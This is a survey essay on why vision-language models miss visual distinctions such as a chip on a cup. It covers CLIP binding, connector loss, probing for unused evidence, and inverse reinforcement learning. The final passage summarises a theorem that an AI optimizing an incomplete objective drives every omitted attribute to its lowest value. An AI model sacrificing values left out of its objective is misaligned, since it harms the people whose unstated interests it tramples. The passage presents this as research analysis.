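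Some CLIP systems do rely on matching summary vectors. One example is image search, where, as Kang and colleagues point out, a search for "not a yellow coat" can return yellow coats. Their paper argues that better training can't fix such errors. They set four conditions for an ideal CLIP:

1. An image should score higher with captions that name what it contains than with captions that name something else. Images of the same object should also be more similar to each other than to images of other objects.
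2. The vectors should show which attribute belongs to which object, which researchers call binding.
3. They should distinguish different positions and spatial relations.
4. They should handle negation.

The paper tries to prove that a set of vectors that meets the first condition can't meet any of the others, including the one for binding.

1. Take an image of a car and a ball. Its ideal vector should be as similar as possible to the vectors for "car" and "ball" and as different as possible from those for all other objects. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best choice points in the direction of car + ball.
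2. A red car should still be close to other cars, but closer to the word "red" than they are. Its vector is therefore roughly the car vector, slightly shortened, plus a small amount p of the vector for "red".
3. If cars and balls are equally neutral about colour, a red ball gets the same amount p of "red", and a black car or ball gets the same amount q of "black".
4. A red car with a black ball then gets (1 − δ)(car + ball) + p·red + q·black, where δ is the small amount of shortening, before any rescaling to length 1. A black car with a red ball gets exactly the same sum. The vectors no longer show which object is red.

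The first condition only requires some scores to be higher than others, but Step 1 assumes more, because it uses the vector that maximizes one formula. Many other vectors also put the scores in the right order. Let s be the vector that the proof assigns to both scenes, scaled to length 1, and let e be a direction at right angles to all the object and colour vectors. Suppose the first scene gets s + 0.2e and the second gets s − 0.2e, both rescaled to length 1, and their captions get the same vectors. Each scene then scores 1 with its own caption and (1 − 0.04)/(1 + 0.04), or about 0.92, with the swapped one. Its scores with single words such as "car" and "dog" all shrink by the same 2%, so their order doesn't change.

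Kang and colleagues say their result holds when the vectors are randomly disturbed, but e isn't random. Training could add it consistently, and including captions with swapped attributes would encourage this. More objects and colours would require more such directions, though Lo's analysis suggests that CLIP-style models have enough dimensions for ordinary two-object captions.

Kang and colleagues' argument about negation depends on strict conditions. They require a phrase and its negation to be less similar than any other pair, and conclude that the vector for "not a cup" must be the exact opposite of the one for "cup". They also require "not a cup" and "not a ball" to be more similar than "cup" and "ball", because most things are neither. These requirements conflict, since reversing both vectors leaves their similarity unchanged. But someone searching for a shelf without chipped cups only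 needs such shelves to score higher than the others, which doesn't require exact opposites. The paper also derives conflicting requirements for position, using three images that share a location or a spatial relation in different combinations.

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) examines what a CLIP model's vectors contain, using artificial scenes with two coloured shapes, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 58% of the time, not much better than guessing.

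They then trained linear probes to predict which of eight possible colours a particular shape had, using either the image vector or the caption vector alone. No pairing of colour and shape appeared in both the training and test data. The probes were 96% accurate on images and 100% on captions.

Comparing these results with the guessing rate of about 12% makes them look more impressive than they are. The researchers also trained encoders to recognize every attribute in a scene without linking attributes to objects, and probes on these reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. CLIP's image vectors still clearly contain more information about binding than those encoders' vectors do. Another test used linear classifiers to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, where a list of the colours and shapes present would not help. They were over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects.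 When probes had to name the colour of each shape, their accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

Both vectors can contain the binding (which colour belongs to which shape) even though their inner product doesn't reflect it. Suppose the image vector's third entry is +1 when the cube is red and the sphere blue, and −1 when the colours are swapped. The caption vector stores the same information in its fourth entry. The caption's third entry and the image's fourth are both 0. A probe can recover the binding from either vector, but the inner product multiplies matching entries, so the binding adds nothing to the score. If we move the caption's fourth entry to the third position, the binding adds +1 for the right caption and −1 for the wrong one.

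Koishigarina and colleagues did something similar with a matrix A, scoring captions by

image vector · (A × caption vector)

Koishigarina and colleagues trained A, a transformation of CLIP's vectors, on captions with swapped attributes and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on new pairings of colour and shape rose from 58% to 95%. Kang and colleagues had predicted that such a transformation couldn't help, so in simple scenes their prediction is wrong for binding, which means matching attributes to objects. Like Lo, Koishigarina and colleagues suspect that CLIP's binding errors come from its training objective, which doesn't reward aligning the binding in the image and text vectors.

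The gain was smaller on ordinary photographs, where a matrix trained on everyday captions raised accuracy on swapped captions from 62% to 74%. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. These experiments mainly concern attributes, so the argument about negation remains largely untested.

Kang and colleagues propose a remedy that works whether or not their proof holds. They compare every word of the caption with every patch of the image and train a small network to score the resulting grid. They also replace the words for relations, such as "left of", with fixed vectors. On What'sUp, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 31% to 64%. This fits Li, Koh and Du's finding that the patches contain spatial detail missing from the summary vector. On one test of negation, accuracy rose only from 42% to 49%.

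### What happens at the connector?

In a VLM, the patch vectors next pass through the connector. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how much it changes them. For each image x, they found the k most similar images before the connector and the k most similar after it. The nearest-neighbour overlap ratio is

R(x, k) = (number of images on both lists) / k

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, for example, the ratio is 2/3.

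On three sets of images from question-answering benchmarks, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of each image's neighbours, while Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth. The highest average for any model tested was 61.6%. Another test used photographs of 200 bird species to check whether an image's five nearest neighbours included a bird of the same species.

| Model | Visual tokens before and after | Overlap | Same species in the nearest five, before | After |
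|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 → 576 | 0.40 | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 576 → 64 | 0.39 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 → 144 | 0.08 | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the neighbours most and more than doubled the success rate. Li, Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen's developers kept training the image encoder along with the rest of the model, while LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

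A low overlap therefore doesn't show that information was lost. Suppose three pictures have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first picture's nearest neighbour is the second. If a connector multiplies the first number in each vector by 3, the first picture's nearest neighbour becomes the third, so its overlap for k = 1 is 0. But dividing the first number by 3 recovers the original vectors. A connector could also erase all information about chips and still have a high overlap, if chips had little effect on which pictures were most similar.

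Their other test comes closer to measuring lost information. They trained a network to reconstruct each patch's original vector from the connector's output, and treated a large error as a sign that information was missing. They then compared the errors in relevant and irrelevant patches, using photographs taken by blind people in which the region containing the answer was marked. LLaVA's answers tended to be less accurate when the errors in relevant patches were larger, but errors in other patches showed no such relationship. In one example, LLaVA answered "18" when asked for the fifth number in a picture. The correct answer was 8, and patches showing that digit had some of the largest reconstruction errors in the image.

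Reconstruction errors in any part of the image were associated with worse answers for Idefics2, but there was no clear relationship for Qwen2.5-VL. Some relationships were weak. On one dataset, the correlation between LLaVA's reconstruction error and the quality of its captions was only −0.08. A large error may also mean that the reconstruction network failed to learn the task, as Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge. For a particular distinction, training the same kind of probe before and after the connector would be more informative. If accuracy dropped from 95% to 55% and more powerful probes did no better, the distinction would probably have been lost in the connector.

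### Will scale align vision and language?

A difference can also get through the connector without the language model linking it to the right word. Some researchers expect this problem to shrink as models grow. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that sufficiently well-trained models converge on equivalent representations, whether they learn from images or text. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues against a strong version of this hypothesis, claiming that a gap will remain at any scale because pictures and text contain different information.

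The first test compared how similar two photographs are with how similar their captions are. Two photographs of a bird on a branch had almost the same caption (cosine 0.97), but the images were quite different (−0.06). Two city scenes had a cosine of 0.96 in the vision model, but their captions had a cosine of only 0.44. Across the dataset, the typical difference between an image model's cosines and a text model's was 3.3 times the difference between two text models' cosines. The difference between two image models' cosines was 1.3 times as large as that between two text models'.

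The threefold gap can't be attributed to the information in images and text alone, though. The same comparison between an ordinary image model and CLIP's image encoder gave 10.9 times the baseline, although both take images. Differences in training can evidently change the cosines more than the difference between pictures and words does.

The paper next tests analogies. In many language models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". Gideoni and colleagues collected images for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 such analogies. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% for every image model. Many of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are hard to show in a few photographs.

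The researchers conclude that no linear map can connect the image and text vectors while preserving the concepts, but their evidence counts against a map from text to images, and a VLM's connector goes from images to text. They prove that a linear map from one set of vectors to the other exists exactly when every linear relation in the first set also holds in the second. The analogies mostly hold in text and fail in images. To rule out a linear connector this way, the researchers would need relations that hold among images and fail in text.

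A training experiment gives better evidence about VLMs. Gideoni and colleagues took an image classifier that recognizes zebras and a language model that can say what a zebra is, and joined them in the LLaVA-1.5 design. They removed every training example they could find that showed or mentioned a zebra, and did the same for 14 other concepts, removing five concepts at a time. The resulting models named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% for models trained on the full data. For smaller captioning models, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

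One of the models described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". Its language model had received information about the stripes and had the word "zebra" in its vocabulary, but hadn't learned to connect them. A robot could fail in the same way if its encoder registered chips and its language model had the word "chipped", but the training examples rarely paired the two. Developers can add examples for something as common as a zebra, but they are less likely to have done so for the particular kinds of damage that one owner cares about.

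The effect of scale is less clear. The larger model did better than the small ones on missing concepts, which may mean scale helps. But the filter may also have missed some examples, since a stricter one roughly halved the larger model's accuracy. Either way, we can't tell from a model with 7 billion parameters what happens in models many times larger.

Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their image encoders. Models whose encoders were better aligned with the language model did better on MMVP and three other benchmarks of common VLM failures. The correlation between alignment and performance was close to zero on two reasoning benchmarks, so better-aligned encoders weren't better at everything. But 26 of the encoders were fine-tuned versions of existing models, so the 37 results aren't fully independent. Gideoni and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't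 shown that improving a given model's alignment reduces its failures.

### How do recent models score on elementary visual tests?

Scores have risen sharply on some tests of basic vision, but not on others. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that in early 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2% on BabyVision, a test of visual skills that need little language. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but no model scored above 20.5% on counting blocks in three-dimensional stacks, where people scored 100%.

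By September, a broader comparison had found much better results. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier models on many kinds of vision task. All six did well at recognizing objects, telling similar things apart, counting and reading text in images. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, matching human performance. The models differed more on other visual reasoning tasks.

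*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) divides human visual perception into 21 abilities and tests them with 2,876 items. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 abilities and tied for first in three more. Eight other models, tested before GPT-6 Astra was added, each tried every item three times. All their attempts failed on 16.0% of the items, including 61.8% of the counting items and 37.2% of the text recognition items. The best scores were only 45.3% on text recognition and 50.0% on visual reasoning.

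The two studies seem to disagree about counting and reading, but they used different images, and either task can be easy or hard depending on the image. A person can count a few cups on a clear table much more easily than overlapping cups in a crowded sink. A good general counting score is therefore weak evidence that a model can count the cups in the sink.

Models have done especially badly on tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests this with 85 items, five for each of 17 tasks, such as counting connected shapes. In July, GPT-5.5 solved 9 items (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (3.5%), while three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 2 items without the pictures, so seeing them gained it only seven. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* and *HumanSightBench* tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, so progress since then may explain part of the contrast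 with their results.

A household robot that inspects cups has to do something similar, following each rim all the way round before moving to the next cup. A model might identify a chip in a close-up but miss it on a crowded shelf. Overall rankings can hide such gaps. On *HumanSightBench*, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored below Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, which could matter to an owner who wants to separate stained cups from clean ones.

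## Why do models get wrong what they have encoded?

A VLM can encode a chip on the rim of a cup and still describe the cup as whole. To find such cases, researchers compare the whole model's written answers to visual questions with answers to the same questions computed directly from the vision encoder's vectors. If the answers computed from the vectors are much more accurate, the encoder passed on evidence that the rest of the model didn't use.

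### Reading the encoder directly

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared four vision encoders with VLMs built on them. All the VLMs used the same language model, and training had left the encoders unchanged. In one task, the VLM gets two photographs of the same scene, taken in different light or from different angles. A dot marks a point in the first photograph, four lettered dots mark candidates in the second, and the VLM has to name the letter of the matching point. The direct readout, which needs no training, takes the encoder's vectors for the marked patches and picks the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the vector for the point in the first photograph.

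The table shows the results for CLIP. Only the readout for distance used a trained component.

| Task | Readout from CLIP | VLM | VLM with a blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two views of a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Match a part between two similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function, such as handles | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 25% |
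| Say which of two objects is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 50% |
| Say which of two paintings shares a style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 50% |
| Find the odd one out among 3D objects | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 25–33% |

On most of these tasks, the VLM did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. It also favoured much the same answer letters in both cases, so its answers mostly reflected the language model's biases.

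Fu and colleagues then looked for where the errors arose. They applied the readout to the visual tokens in the connector and in each layer of the language model, and accuracy mostly held up until the last layer, where it fell on some tasks. To test whether the prompt was the problem, they put up to ten extra vectors in front of it and trained these on 1,000 examples of the task. Such vectors don't have to correspond to words, so in principle they can do anything ten extra tokens of text could, but they helped only slightly. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the connector or the encoder.

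The researchers gave the readout an advantage by telling it which patches to compare, while the VLM had to find the dots and read the letters, so part of the gap may come from trouble with the markers. The encoder also wasn't always adequate. For matching parts by function, CLIP's readout barely beat guessing, and the readout from another encoder, SigLIP, didn't beat it. But the large gaps on the other tasks also appeared in three widely used VLMs whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

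### How many errors come from unused evidence?

A gap in average accuracy doesn't show what went wrong in a particular answer. Veikherman and colleagues therefore estimate what share of a model's errors are utilization failures. Let φ be 1 if the model's representation of the picture contains enough evidence for the right answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity they want is

μ = P(φ = 1 | error)

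The remaining errors, a share of 1 − μ, are representation failures. Nobody can observe φ, so μ is estimated with a probe M, which outputs 1 if it finds evidence for the right answer. The estimate is the share of errors with M = 1.

Their questions ask for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph and list the possible answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes). To answer, the model needs evidence of where the object is and evidence of the attribute. The probe for attributes, VELens, works in four steps:

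1. Take the visual tokens that cover the object. At each layer of the language model, apply the model's own output step, which normally ranks possible next words. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary for each visual token.
2. Compare the right word with its rivals. If "yellow" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the token scores 0.8.
3. Average the scores over the object's tokens, which gives one number per layer.
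4. Pass these numbers to a small classifier, trained on other labelled objects, which decides whether the attribute is present.

A separate probe checks for the object by measuring how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the patches that show it. M is 1 only if both probes succeed. Together they reached an AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, better than the alternatives Veikherman and colleagues tried.

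A probe can miss evidence or pick up a correlated cue instead. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues altered the pictures without changing the right answers. They hid evidence by adding noise to the object and highlighted it by blurring everything else. Let M₋ be the probe's result after hiding and M₊ its result after highlighting. If all probabilities refer to the model's original errors, then

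1 − P(M = 0) / P(M₋ = 0) ≤ μ ≤ P(M = 1) / P(M₊ = 1)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probe detects the evidence in 70% of the errors. It detects it in 20% after the evidence is hidden and in 90% after it is highlighted.

- **Lower bound.** The 30% consists of cases where the evidence was encoded but the probe missed it, and cases where the evidence was missing and the probe correctly found nothing. Assume that the probe finds nothing in at least 80% of the cases with missing evidence. Those cases then contribute at least 0.8(1 − μ) to the 30%, so 1 − μ is at most 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%, and μ is at least 62.5%.
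- **Upper bound.** Assume that the probe succeeds in at least 90% of the cases where the evidence was encoded. Those cases contribute at least 0.9μ to the 70%, so μ is at most 0.7/0.9, or about 77.8%.

Veikherman and colleagues call the two assumptions together probe dominance. The first is that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is missing as it does after the noise. The second is that it succeeds at least as often when evidence is encoded as it does after highlighting. Both are plausible, because moderate noise leaves some of the evidence in place and highlighting doesn't always work. But nobody can check them directly without knowing φ. If the probe in the example found nothing in only 60% of the cases with missing evidence, the true lower bound would be 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 50%.

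For the real models, Veikherman and colleagues estimate that utilization failures make up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Highlighting hardly changed the probe's success rate, so the upper bounds are not very informative.

The main conclusion, that utilization failures make up at least half of each model's errors, would fail for LLaVA only if the probe indicated evidence in more than 69% of the cases where there was none. For Qwen, the threshold is 40%. The conclusion is therefore quite safe for LLaVA and less so for Qwen.

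Some of the errors may belong to neither type. To keep the lists of options short, the study merged the dataset's labels, so that "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" both count as "triangular", and "silver" counts as "gray". A model that answers "round" for an octagonal sign gets the question wrong, although it may have encoded the sign's shape correctly and used that information. The published figures don't show how many errors are like this.

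As a further check, Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the weight that text tokens gave to the object's patches by about seven, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others, but it also made almost 5% of the right answers wrong. The higher correction rate in the first group supports the diagnosis, but three quarters of the supposed utilization failures remained, and the method requires someone to mark the object first. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) avoids this by highlighting the regions to which the model's deep layers attend. This method needs no training and improved accuracy in four families of VLM.

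The estimates that 70% and 84% of errors are utilization failures come from two models with 7 billion parameters each and from three attributes, so they may not hold for a robot's errors about chips. Colour and material usually show in every patch of an object, while a chip may affect only one. Shape, which depends on the outline, was the hardest of the three attributes for the probe. Small details probably cause more representation failures, though we can't tell from this study how many more. Counting and spatial relations would need different probes, as Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge. If a question also requires outside knowledge, such as which company made a car, a wrong answer may come from missing knowledge, which makes representation and utilization failures hard to separate.

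### Do models need a word for what they see?

VELens finds evidence by looking for words, so it can't be used on a visual detail that has no name. Models may have a similar limitation. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that VLMs turn what they see into words and then compare the words. This works for a bicycle's pedal, but not for the place where two tubes of its frame meet.

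They tested the idea with the same kind of matching task as Fu and colleagues, using three pairs of conditions. The first pair was named and unnamed points on everyday objects and animals. The second was common shapes, such as stars, and random squiggles. The third was the faces of celebrities that the model could recognize and the faces of invented people. Each model answered either at once or after reasoning step by step. A direct readout compared the internal vectors for the marked regions, at whichever layer of the language model worked best. These are the results for Qwen3VL-8B, where guessing scores 25%:

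| What the model had to match | Immediate answer | Step-by-step answer | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Known faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The gap between the readout and the better of the two answers was 3.3 percentage points when the points had names and 13.7 when they didn't. Most of the other models also had a larger gap for things without names. One exception was InternVL3.5-2B on the points, but its immediate answers were close to guessing even when the points had names.

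Step-by-step reasoning helped when the model could name what it saw. On common shapes, it raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 54.1% to 97.3%. On squiggles, it lowered Qwen3VL-8B's score by 19.4 points, because the model invented descriptions of the shapes and then reasoned from them. Reasoning first could also hurt when the model had names to use, as on known faces, where the smallest Qwen model fell from 77.1% to 59.2%.

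The logit lens shows part of the naming process. In Gemma3-12B, the top word for a patch of a star was unrelated to the picture for about 30 layers. Then words such as "triangle" and "pointed" appeared, followed by "star" and finally "five". For a patch of a squiggle, the top word was "legs".

If missing names cause the problem, teaching the model names should help. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to name each squiggle from a single picture, but didn't train them to compare two pictures. They tried three sets of names: ordinary objects such as "cup", human names such as "John", and random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

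| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B on squiggles | Gemma3-4B on squiggles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary objects | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names helped, even the meaningless strings, but the best set differed between the models. The fine-tuned Qwen model's written reasoning no longer described the shapes. It gave the reference and one of the options the same name, such as "brick".

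Fine-tuning models directly on the matching task can also close the gap, without using names. After the researchers fine-tuned the original models on 1,000 pairs of pictures, both matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. They could also match small mazes, which they had never trained on and couldn't have had names for. On medium-sized mazes, Qwen3VL-2B's score rose from 28.6% to 90.5%, and Gemma3-4B's rose from 31.9% to 99.3%. Their scores were lower on the largest mazes, at 62.8% and 81.1%. The Qwen model also improved by 16 percentage points on matching faces and 10.7 on matching locations in photographs. So these models can compare visual details directly, but their original training seems not to have taught them to do it.

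### Comparing two pictures

A robot might check a cup for damage by comparing it with an older photograph of it. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) examines this kind of comparison and disputes part of the explanation based on names. Like the readout in *Hidden in plain sight*, the one Shahgir and colleagues used has the advantage of being given the regions to compare. In Zhang's version of the squiggle task, the right option is an exact copy of the reference, so a readout of the marked regions is already almost perfect on the encoder's output and mostly shows that the pixels match.

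Zhang therefore used a probe that reads only the model's state at the position where it produces its answer. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of the questions correctly, while this probe reached 64%. Both figures were higher for common shapes, but the gap was nearly the same. After a correction for the model's preference for certain letters, the gap was 21 points for squiggles and 19 for common shapes. Having a name for a shape evidently helps the model make the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the model often fails to report a comparison it has already made.

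Models that get wrong what they have encoded are hard to correct. Zhang removed the signal that a probe had detected, and in other runs made it two or four times as strong. Neither change altered the model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points, so the output evidently didn't depend on that signal.

Qwen3-VL-8B failed differently on photographs of different objects of the same kind. When it had to match, for example, the same part of two different animals, it answered 43.8% correctly, and the probe at the answer position did no better. But a readout from the visual tokens scored 16 points higher than that probe. The tokens for each picture contained the information, but the model compared them only weakly, and the result never reached the answer position.

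Zhang traced the comparison to a small set of attention heads, 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B, which let tokens of the second picture use information from the first. Redistributing these heads' attention lowered accuracy by up to 32 points, while doing the same to other heads lowered it by at most 7. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on the photographs by 25 to 28 points.

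Both patterns are utilization failures, but they need different fixes. For exact copies, the model already has the result and has to learn to report it, whereas for similar parts of different objects, it still has to learn to make the comparison properly. A probe on the visual tokens alone would not reveal this difference.

### Judging a slant

The markers and letters used in matching tasks may cause some of the errors. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) avoided both by asking VLMs to give a surface's slant in degrees. The surfaces were covered in dots, and only the changes in the dots' size and spacing revealed the slant.

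The models kept giving the same few answers, usually 0°, 45° or −45°, whatever the real slant was. The researchers varied the wording from technical to everyday, explained how slant distorts the dots, and added four solved examples. None of this reliably helped, and median errors stayed above 40°.

The visual tokens that the language model receives still contained information about the slant. The researchers averaged these tokens and fitted a linear probe to predict the slant. On new pictures, the probe's average error was 14.5° for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 10.2° for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across 400 pictures, the probes predicted more than 330 different angles for each of the three models tested this way.

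Fine-tuning reduced the Qwen model's own average error from 48.3° to 4.7° and raised the number of different answers it gave from 3 to 171, though the model still favoured certain angles. Its final error was much smaller than the probe's, probably because averaging the tokens discards information about where the dots are. The probe therefore seems to have understated how much information was available to the model.

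The researchers speculate that training on text may be part of the cause, because a model has to write 42.5° as separate tokens and nothing in its training directly rewards an answer for being close. If they are right, a robot might be able to say whether a cup is chipped but be poor at saying how wide the chip is.

### Can the language model make up for a weak encoder?

Other experiments suggest that the language model is less likely to be the source of these errors. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three VLMs with CLIP encoders. They switched off parts of attention so that the vector for each patch contained less information about its surroundings. The language model largely made up for the loss.

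*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also finds that the language model improves the visual representation it receives. In the paper's probing tests, the best value vectors of the image tokens did better at finding matching points than the representation that entered the language model.

These results are compatible with the failures above. A language model can combine information from several patches, which may make an object easier to identify, but it can't restore a detail that none of the patches contain. In Takishita and colleagues' experiment, the missing context was still available from other patches. They also found that CLIP's vectors contain meaning that the language model can read easily. Naming a familiar object draws on this kind of information, but comparing squiggles or estimating an angle doesn't, so the same language model can do well at the first task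 and badly at the others.

The encoder is also not always good enough. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing CLIP with a stronger encoder raised scores on telling apart closely related categories by 4.5 points in models whose connectors were first trained in a separate stage, and by 2.8 points in the others. These gains suggest that CLIP had not encoded everything the models needed in a form they could use. Some of the CLIP-blind pairs may also be cases where the encoder left out the necessary information.

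### What can the user do?

If the robot encodes the chip but doesn't use that information, it may help for the owner to name the feature to look for, say where to look, or ask about one cup at a time. In Kwon's experiment on what senders want, a plain instruction worked about as well as changing the model's internal state. But that model could already praise or criticize, and only had to choose between them. Changing the wording did little for slant, and even trained prompt vectors did little for the tasks in *Hidden in plain sight*. In such cases the model seems unable to use the evidence it encodes to reach the answer, and developers may have to fine-tune it to do so.

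Asking a robot's model to reason step by step can make its answers worse. If the owner wants to find a cup by an odd swirl in its glaze, the model may invent a description of the swirl and match that instead of the swirl itself. Teaching it a name for the pattern could work better, if the owner can fine-tune the model or have a developer do so.

If the chip is missing from the representation, no request will help. Trying several wordings can give the owner evidence about whether it is missing. Suppose the question comes after the image and the test uses equal numbers of chipped and whole cups. If the chip isn't encoded, every wording has an expected accuracy of 50%, so a wording that gets 90% right on a fresh set of cups shows that it was encoded, even if ten other wordings failed. If every wording fails, the chip may still be encoded, as happened with the slanted surfaces, and someone with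 access to the model's internal vectors would have to run a probe to find out.

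## What goes wrong when an agent lacks a distinction its user relies on?

If a chatbot wrongly describes a cup as whole, the owner can look at the cup and ignore the answer. If a robot makes the same mistake, the chipped cup ends up on the shelf, and whatever the robot does next starts from a kitchen where it is mixed in with the others. An agent, meaning a system that acts over many steps, also has more chances to go wrong. With a 2% chance of an error at each step, and errors that are independent of each other, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

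1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

Errors from a lost distinction aren't independent, though. Suppose the robot puts away 50 cups, one of them chipped, and treats them all as whole. Its error rate is also 2%, but it will shelve the chipped cup after every wash.

### Learning what a person wants by watching

The owner might hope that the robot will learn from watching how people handle the cups. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives each act in each situation a number, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards. An observer watches someone act and looks for the reward function that best explains the behaviour:

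P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, P(R) is its prior probability, and P(path | R) is the probability that someone who wanted R would take that path. To calculate P(path | R), the observer has to assume what the person expected each action to do. Most methods assume that the person knows the environment as it really is.

Rane and colleagues (2023) study what happens when this assumption is wrong. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knew will conclude that she prefers fast food.

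Their alternative is to infer the reward function together with the person's construal, the simplified picture of the environment that the person plans with. For example, suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, she goes to the bakery, which is open to the street. On the other two, she could reach a bakery only through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Assume she does what her preferences and beliefs imply 95% of the time, and that the four combinations below start out equally likely.

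| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

An observer who considers only the "yes" rows gives the bakery a probability of 5%, while one who considers all four rows gives it about 90%.

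Rane and colleagues ran this comparison in simulated mazes whose obstacles contained some passable squares, called "notches", in a lighter colour. In the hardest scenario, the simulated person preferred a pink goal but didn't know about notches, and could reach the pink goal without them in only one of three mazes. The model that inferred only rewards wrongly assigned a high probability to the person preferring the yellow goal. The joint model correctly inferred the preference for pink. When the person understood notches, the joint model did as well as the rewards-only model.

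The paper also gives a bound on how much reward an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × r × d / (1 − γ)²

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and r is the size of the largest reward. The largest total difference, for any one act, between the outcome probabilities the person expects and the real ones is d. With γ = 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and with γ = 0.99 it is 9,900.

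The simulations are better evidence than this bound, which limits the loss but doesn't show that any occurs. The bound is also uninformative for the mazes. When γ = 0.9, mistaking a passage for a wall gives d = 2 and a bound of 180r, but total reward always lies between −10r and 10r, so the loss can never exceed 20r.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest scenario, 70% inferred the right preference, and in the other three, 98% or 99% did. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the other model's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that people may overlook notches and think a goal is out of reach. So the study shows that people can allow for a missing concept after a hint, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted.

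In the mazes, the person lacks a concept and the observer wrongly assumes that they have it. The observer can also be the one who lacks a concept. Suppose the owner always leaves the chipped cup on the shelf when guests come, and that cup is the only blue one. A robot that can't represent chips may conclude that the owner dislikes blue. The joint model wouldn't prevent this, because it is limited to the concepts its designers gave it. Rane and colleagues built in the notches by hand and acknowledge that real settings have countless more features.

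### Objectives that leave something out

We can't give a robot a goal about chips if it can't represent them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when an objective leaves out something that people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs, and each attribute has a minimum value.

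Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve something the objective includes, and get a higher score.

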